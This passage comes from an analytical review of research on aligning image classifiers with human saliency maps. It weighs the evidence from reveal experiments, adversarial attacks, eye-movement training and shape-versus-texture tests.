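Fel and colleagues used the 200 photographs that have Clicktionary maps. Half show animals (border collies, horses, great white sharks, bald eagles and panthers) and half show vehicles (trailer trucks, sports cars, speedboats, airliners and school buses). They converted the photographs to greyscale and made versions that revealed only part of the object:

1. An algorithm starts at the pixel that people marked as most important and grows one connected region outwards, favouring pixels with high importance.
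2. The region stops growing when it covers a chosen share of the important pixels, from 1% to 100%. At 100%, the picture shows every pixel with an importance above zero.
3. The region goes in the centre of a noise background, which is a phase-scrambled copy of the same photograph. Phase scrambling keeps the mixture of coarse and fine patterns but shifts them around so that no object is visible.

The participants were 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, and participants had another 150 milliseconds to press a key for "animal" or "not an animal". (The main text gives this total of 550 milliseconds, while the appendix gives 650.) The time limit was meant to restrict people to a first, rapid pass of visual processing, the phase that most image networks resemble. Each person saw each photograph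 only once, with a set amount of it revealed, so nobody could recognize a fragment from having seen more of the photograph earlier.

The networks classified the same pictures. Fel and colleagues counted an answer as "animal" if the most probable of the network's 1,000 categories was an animal. They plotted accuracy against the share of important pixels revealed, which gave one decision curve for people and one for each network. People answering quickly make mistakes even on complete pictures, so the researchers normalized each curve by the observer's accuracy on complete pictures. The comparison therefore measures how quickly accuracy rises as more of the object appears.

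Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones had less human-like curves, and the relatively inaccurate BagNet33 matched the human curve best. Harmonized networks broke this pattern, most clearly the harmonized ViT, which was both accurate and close to the human curve. The ordinary ViT converted the revealed features into correct answers less efficiently than people or the harmonized networks did. Fel and colleagues plot the scores but do not give the numbers in the text.

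The harmonizer's loss doesn't include partly hidden images or human answers, so if training on the maps caused this improvement, it did so as a side effect. The simplest way training could change only the saliency map is to shift every logit by the same amount. The improvement is evidence against that explanation, because such a shift could not have moved the curve.

### Other explanations for the human-like curves

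The experiment tests whether the marked region is enough for a correct answer, but not whether the network needs that region when the rest of the photograph is visible. A harmonized network could recognize a border collie from its face alone and still depend mostly on the lawn in ordinary photographs.

Fel and colleagues also did not report a version of the test that revealed equally large regions elsewhere on the object. Without one, we can't tell whether harmonized networks became better at using faces or at using any fragment of the object. In Ying and colleagues' visual question answering experiments, hiding random regions during training produced most of the improvement on pictures that showed only the important regions. Harmonized networks did not train on images with hidden regions, but they did train with mixup, which blends photographs and partly obscures the objects in them. Training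 with mixup, rather than with the maps, could explain some of the difference between the two ViTs.

The centre bias of ClickMe maps could also have helped. In this experiment, everything useful is in the middle, surrounded by noise, so a network that had only learned to favour the middle would do well whatever features it used there.

The backgrounds are also unlike anything in ImageNet, and a network that is generally steadier under noise would lose less accuracy on them. The result by Anders and colleagues on the data manifold implies that two networks can differ on such pictures and still decide alike about ordinary photographs. Each background is a scrambled copy of the same photograph, so it keeps some of that photograph's overall statistics, which a network might use to tell fur from metal.

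The normalization can also distort the comparison. Suppose each observer's accuracy is divided by its accuracy on intact images, which is 96% for one observer and 80% for another. With almost nothing visible, both guess correctly half the time, so their normalized curves start at about 0.52 and 0.63. The less accurate observer then seems to need less information. People under time pressure make errors, which raises the start of their curve, so a less accurate network would match it better. This could account for part of the trade-off among ordinary networks. It doesn't explain the harmonized ViT well, because that network was more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary ViT.

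BagNet33's high score shows that a network can gain accuracy at about the human rate while combining the parts of an object very differently from people. A BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, here 33 pixels wide, without using their arrangement. It can't recognize a face by the positions of the eyes, nose and ears unless they fit in one patch. Yet BagNet33's curve resembled the human curve more than any other ordinary network's did.

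Fel and colleagues also checked whether networks with human-like maps had human-like curves. The table gives the rank correlations across networks.

| Pair of scores | Ordinary networks only | Harmonized networks included |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with ClickMe maps and with human decision curves | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement with Clicktionary maps and with human decision curves | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Agreement with ClickMe maps and with Clicktionary maps | 0.77 | 0.85 |

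The correlation of 0.21 was not statistically significant, even though the Clicktionary maps belong to the same photographs the experiment used and determined which pixels it revealed. So for ordinary networks, a human-like gradient map on these pictures was a poor guide to how well the network could use the pixels that people had marked.

The higher correlations in the last column show that harmonized networks tend to score high on both measures. Fel and colleagues take the increase as a sign that harmonization aligned both where networks find important features and how they use them. But a few networks with high scores on both measures would raise the correlation whatever the cause, which could also be greater robustness or a preference for the centre.

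The reveal experiment is moderately good evidence that harmonization changed how the networks respond to images, especially because the ViT changed so much. It is much weaker evidence that harmonized networks rely on diagnostic features in ordinary photographs.

### Adversarial attacks on harmonized networks

*Adversarial alignment* reports adversarial attacks on 283 existing networks and 14 networks trained with the harmonizer. The Brown group chose 1,000 ImageNet validation images, each from a different category. For every network and image, they searched for the smallest change to the image that altered the network's answer. They recorded the size of the change and the rank correlation between the change and the image's ClickMe map. A high correlation means the attack fell mostly on the parts people consider important.

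More accurate networks needed larger attacks, but these attacks matched the human maps less. For example, attacks on MixNet-L, which has 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet, had a correlation of 0.38 with the human maps, while attacks on a giant transformer with 89.6% accuracy had a correlation of −0.15. Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps significantly better than attacks on any ordinary network. In a picture of a monkey, they distorted the face and left the rest almost untouched.

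This test adds evidence beyond the gradient maps. An attack succeeds only if another category's logit overtakes the original category's, and a shift shared by every logit can't change which is higher. If the harmonizer had only put a human-looking pattern into such a shift, the attacks would not have moved onto the monkey's face. They did, so that explanation for the improved maps is unlikely.

However, attacks and gradient maps are closely related. Suppose a two-class network has a logit difference of $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The smallest change that brings the image to the decision boundary is

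$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

This change has the same pattern as $w$, the gradient of the logit difference, apart from its sign and size. In a real network the gradient varies from place to place, but a small attack will still mostly follow it. Training the gradient to resemble human maps will therefore tend to make attacks resemble them too. The attacks also consist of faint patterns that real photographs don't contain, so they are weak evidence of what happens when someone covers the whole face.

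Harmonized networks generally tolerated larger attacks than their ordinary counterparts, which is relevant to the regularization view. The average attack on a harmonized ResNet50 had a size of 14.69 (the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pixel values), compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet50 that was 14% less accurate. Harmonized networks thus seem steadier under small changes in general, which might also help them cope with the noisy backgrounds of the reveal experiment.

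The group trained controls for four architectures, including the ViT, using cross-entropy without the full harmonizer loss. The 2022 reveal experiment lacked these controls, and running it on them would show how much of the ViT's improvement came from the recipe. *Adversarial alignment* doesn't report separate scores for them in its main-text results.

### An earlier network trained on ClickMe

Before developing the harmonizer, the Brown group used ClickMe maps to train attention inside a network. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, added an attention module called GALA to a ResNet-50 at six layers. The module produces a mask $A$ and multiplies the layer's activity $U$ by it:

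$$U' = U \odot A$$

An extra loss pushes the mask towards the ClickMe map. The networks were trained from scratch on about 329,000 images with maps and tested on about 17,600 others. The table gives each network's accuracy and the share of the variation in ClickMe maps that its features explained, scaled so that 100 equals the agreement between people. SE-ResNet-50 is an existing network with a simpler kind of attention.

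| Network | Top-1 accuracy | ClickMe variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.3% | 43.6 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 33.8% | 64.4 |
| GALA without ClickMe training | 46.1% | 64.2 |
| GALA with ClickMe training | 50.7% | 88.6 |

ClickMe training raised accuracy by 4.6 points on the same architecture. Training the mask on boxes around the objects worked less well than training it on ClickMe maps. Applying the map loss to the features of a ResNet-50 without the attention module did not improve accuracy. The box result suggests that the finer content of the maps matters and that not just any map loss would have given the same benefit, although a box also gives the network less precise information than a map, and neither control used shuffled maps.

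Unlike a gradient map, the mask is part of the calculation that produces the answer. A zero in the mask removes the activity at that position from that path through the network. But a shortcut connection adds unmasked activity from the earlier layer back in, so information about the lawn around a dog can still reach the output. The masks also act deep in the network, on a 14-by-14 grid where each position already combines information from a wider part of the image. A mask that highlights a dog's face therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores everything around it.

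Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues tested people on partly revealed pictures. They briefly showed 120 participants 80 images, half of which contained animals. One group saw regions chosen by ClickMe maps, and the other saw regions chosen by Salicon maps, which record where people move a mouse while freely viewing images. The ClickMe group reached its best performance when 40% of the ClickMe features were visible, or 6% of the pixels. The Salicon group reached its best performance only with the full image. ClickMe regions are therefore enough for people to recognize an animal quickly. The main text reports no such test on the networks trained with those maps.

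### Annotations of fake faces

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, tested human maps on the task of telling photographs of faces from synthetic ones, using test images that differed from the training images. They asked 363 people to choose the real or the fake face in a pair and mark the regions that supported their choice. The participants were right 69.2% of the time. After discarding annotations from wrong answers, the researchers had 1,821 training images with maps.

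The loss compares these maps with a class activation map, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by the weights of the predicted class:

$$s^{(c)} = \sum_n w_n^{(c)} f_n$$

Boyd and colleagues tested the networks on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 synthetic ones from six generators. On all four architectures, training with human maps worked better than training on labels alone. It also beat ordinary training on seven times as many images, and training with automatic masks that covered the whole face. Training an existing synthetic-face detector with human maps raised its AUC from 0.554 to 0.591, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 across runs, which is still poor because guessing gives 0.5.

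Both networks in the comparison with face masks had a map loss, so the result suggests that it mattered which parts of the face people marked. But all the faces were aligned, so the eyes and mouth appeared in nearly the same place in every image. A single average map might have worked as well as individual ones, and the main experiments don't include that control. The test was also less strict than Boyd and colleagues describe. They write that they withheld all six generators from training, but the training set includes faces from StyleGAN2, one of the six.

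A shared shift could also alter this kind of map, because adding $v_n$ to $w_n^{(c)}$ for every class adds $\sum_n v_n f_n$ to every class's map and the same amount to every logit. CYBORG's training must have changed more than this, because detection improved. Boyd and colleagues would have had to alter the eyes and mouth in the test faces to find out whether the networks came to rely on them, and the main text describes no such test.

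### Training on eye movements

van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022), in *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the training images instead of adding a map loss. They recorded the eye movements of 49 people (and excluded one for poor calibration) as they categorized photographs of twelve kinds of object. They then retrained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on one of three versions of the images: unaltered, blurred where people had looked little, or blurred where people had looked most. The last version is a reversed control.

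They then tested the networks on other photographs and compared their Grad-CAM maps with where people looked. The table's third column of figures gives the median correlation, after a transformation that hardly affects values this small. The face score compares the map's values inside and outside the face, and people's eye movements scored 2.74.

| Training images | Share of image blurred | Accuracy | Agreement with human gaze | Face score |
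|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 88.3% | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Blurred where people looked little | 76% | 82.2% | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Blurred where people looked most | 24% | 81.1% | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Blurring the parts that people looked at made the network's saliency maps less like human maps, but keeping only those parts sharp did not make them more alike. This may be because van Dyck and colleagues retrained only the final layer, so the network could change how much weight it gave to existing features but could not learn new ones.

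Blurring 76% of each image reduced accuracy slightly less than blurring the 24% that people looked at most. This suggests that the most-viewed parts contain a lot of useful information for their size, which fits the idea that a network can achieve a low classification loss by using what people use. The result doesn't show which regions each trained network relied on. Testing all three networks on both kinds of blurred image would have measured that directly.

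*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, by Ethan Knights, describes a method closer to map-alignment training. Tuning the ViT on human fixation maps did not change its accuracy. For ImageNet, the data were 222 times more likely if the tuned and original networks were equally accurate than if their accuracy differed. The ratio was 243 for ImageNet images with distortions such as snow and fog, and 89 for ObjectNet.

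If the tuned network had stopped relying on backgrounds, we might expect higher accuracy on ObjectNet's varied backgrounds, as Chefer and colleagues found after training on object masks. The equal accuracy fits the view that training changed mainly the map. But the maps changed very little. Human fixations were more concentrated than the original network's attention by 0.43 bits of entropy, a measure of how widely a map is spread, and training closed 0.04 bits of that gap. Such a small change in attention might not affect accuracy even if accuracy depended heavily on attention. Training could also have changed which images the network gets wrong without changing its overall accuracy.

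The same approach failed on a ResNet-50. The correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and human fixations fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that a transformer's attention can change separately from its knowledge of objects, while a convolutional network has no separate attention component. If so, a ViT's attention would be easy to align with human maps, and for that reason would be weak evidence about which features produce its answers.

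Other recent work also mostly reports accuracy. *Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025) describes a ViT that combines human gaze data with the network's own features. Its test accuracy peaked at about 84%, compared with about 81% for ordinary fine-tuning. Since the gaze data enter the network's features, part of the gain may come from the added information about where people looked.

*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that earlier studies often merged: whether a map covers the correct region and whether it is faithful. Its loss rewards a Grad-CAM map for high average values inside an object mask and low ones outside it. For a ViT trained on pet photographs, the overlap between map and mask (shared area divided by total area covered) was 80.2%, compared with 3.2% for a method that took its target regions from another network.

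Hundal and colleagues also report that faithfulness improved by over 35% compared with recent methods, with similar or better accuracy on new images. This goes further than measuring the maps alone. However, the masks cover whole objects, so the result doesn't show whether training on maps of the parts people find diagnostic has the same effect. Faithfulness scores are also hard to compare between networks when each score is based on the network's own map.

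### Using the same region but a different feature

Even a matched removal test on a harmonized network would leave one part of the question open. A network may need a dog's face because it recognizes the texture of the fur there, while people recognize the arrangement of eyes, nose and ears. Covering the face removes both. Imagine two networks, one that uses only the fur on the face and one that uses only the arrangement:

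| Test | Network that uses fur | Network that uses arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Highlights the face | Highlights the face |
| Hide the face | Fails | Fails |
| Show only the face | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Cut the face into small pieces and shuffle them | Succeeds | Fails |
| Keep the arrangement but replace the fur with a cat's | Fails | Succeeds |

The first three tests concern the region, and both networks pass or both fail each one. Only the last two tests, which change one feature and preserve the other, distinguish the networks. The harmonizer's loss also can't favour either network, because the human map is the same for both. Fel similarly argues in his thesis that saliency maps show where a network looks but not what it detects there.

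The best-known test of this kind, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019), uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. After training on images with randomly replaced textures, the same architecture chose the shape about 81% of the time. The researchers shifted the network towards shape by making texture useless during training, much as others had done with grey squares.

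In ordinary photographs, texture and shape almost always indicate the same object, so a network can learn to use either one. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* cites this as one reason networks rely more on texture. Testing harmonized networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture would show whether harmonization moves them towards shape, but there appear to be no published results from such a test.

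*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the earlier conclusion drawn from conflict pictures. It suppresses features and measures the effect on accuracy. Conflict pictures show which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, while suppression shows how well it performs without one of them. A network can prefer texture in conflict pictures without needing it. Suppose it gives texture a weight of 3 and shape a weight of 2, and either cue is enough for a correct answer. It will follow texture in every conflict, but removing texture won't reduce its accuracy.

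The newer experiment still found that an ordinary ResNet50 and people had significantly different accuracies in every suppression condition. The effect sizes, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, ranged from 8.69 to 39.83, which means the differences were extremely consistent but not necessarily many points wide. So even if the label "texture bias" is wrong, an ordinary network doesn't depend on features to the same degree that people do.

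Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until people could no longer name the object. At the last recognizable step, called a minimal recognizable image, a tiny further reduction could make the picture unrecognizable to most people. The pictures before and after that reduction show nearly the same region, so a large difference in recognition must come from a particular feature that was lost, such as the tip of an ear or the junction of two lines. The networks they tested did not show the same sharp drop.

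Such pairs could reveal whether a harmonized network depends on the same details as people. The reveal experiment can't do this because it averages over images. If people recognize 50 of 100 pictures at some level of revelation and a network recognizes the other 50, their curves meet at that point although they agree on no picture. Comparing answers image by image would expose the difference. But Fel and colleagues note that earlier comparisons with minimal images used older networks and only tens of pictures. Fairness is also a problem, because the cropping stops where people fail, and a network may have equally sharp limits in other places.

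Psychologists have argued for directly testing functional features, meaning those that change the answer when the experimenter varies them. Daube and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior in understandable functional features*, used faces from a computer model that let them control shape and texture, so they could test which features influenced people's judgements and whether the same features influenced a network's. Schyns and colleagues (2022), in *Degrees of algorithmic equivalence between the brain and its DNN models*, argue more generally that a model can predict human answers while processing different features.

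Linsley and colleagues report that harmonization helped networks better predict activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. This suggests that training on human maps changed the networks' internal features. But fur and the arrangement of facial features usually occur together in photographs of dogs, so a network that uses fur could also predict the activity of brain cells that respond to the arrangement. Separating the two requires pictures in which only one changes.
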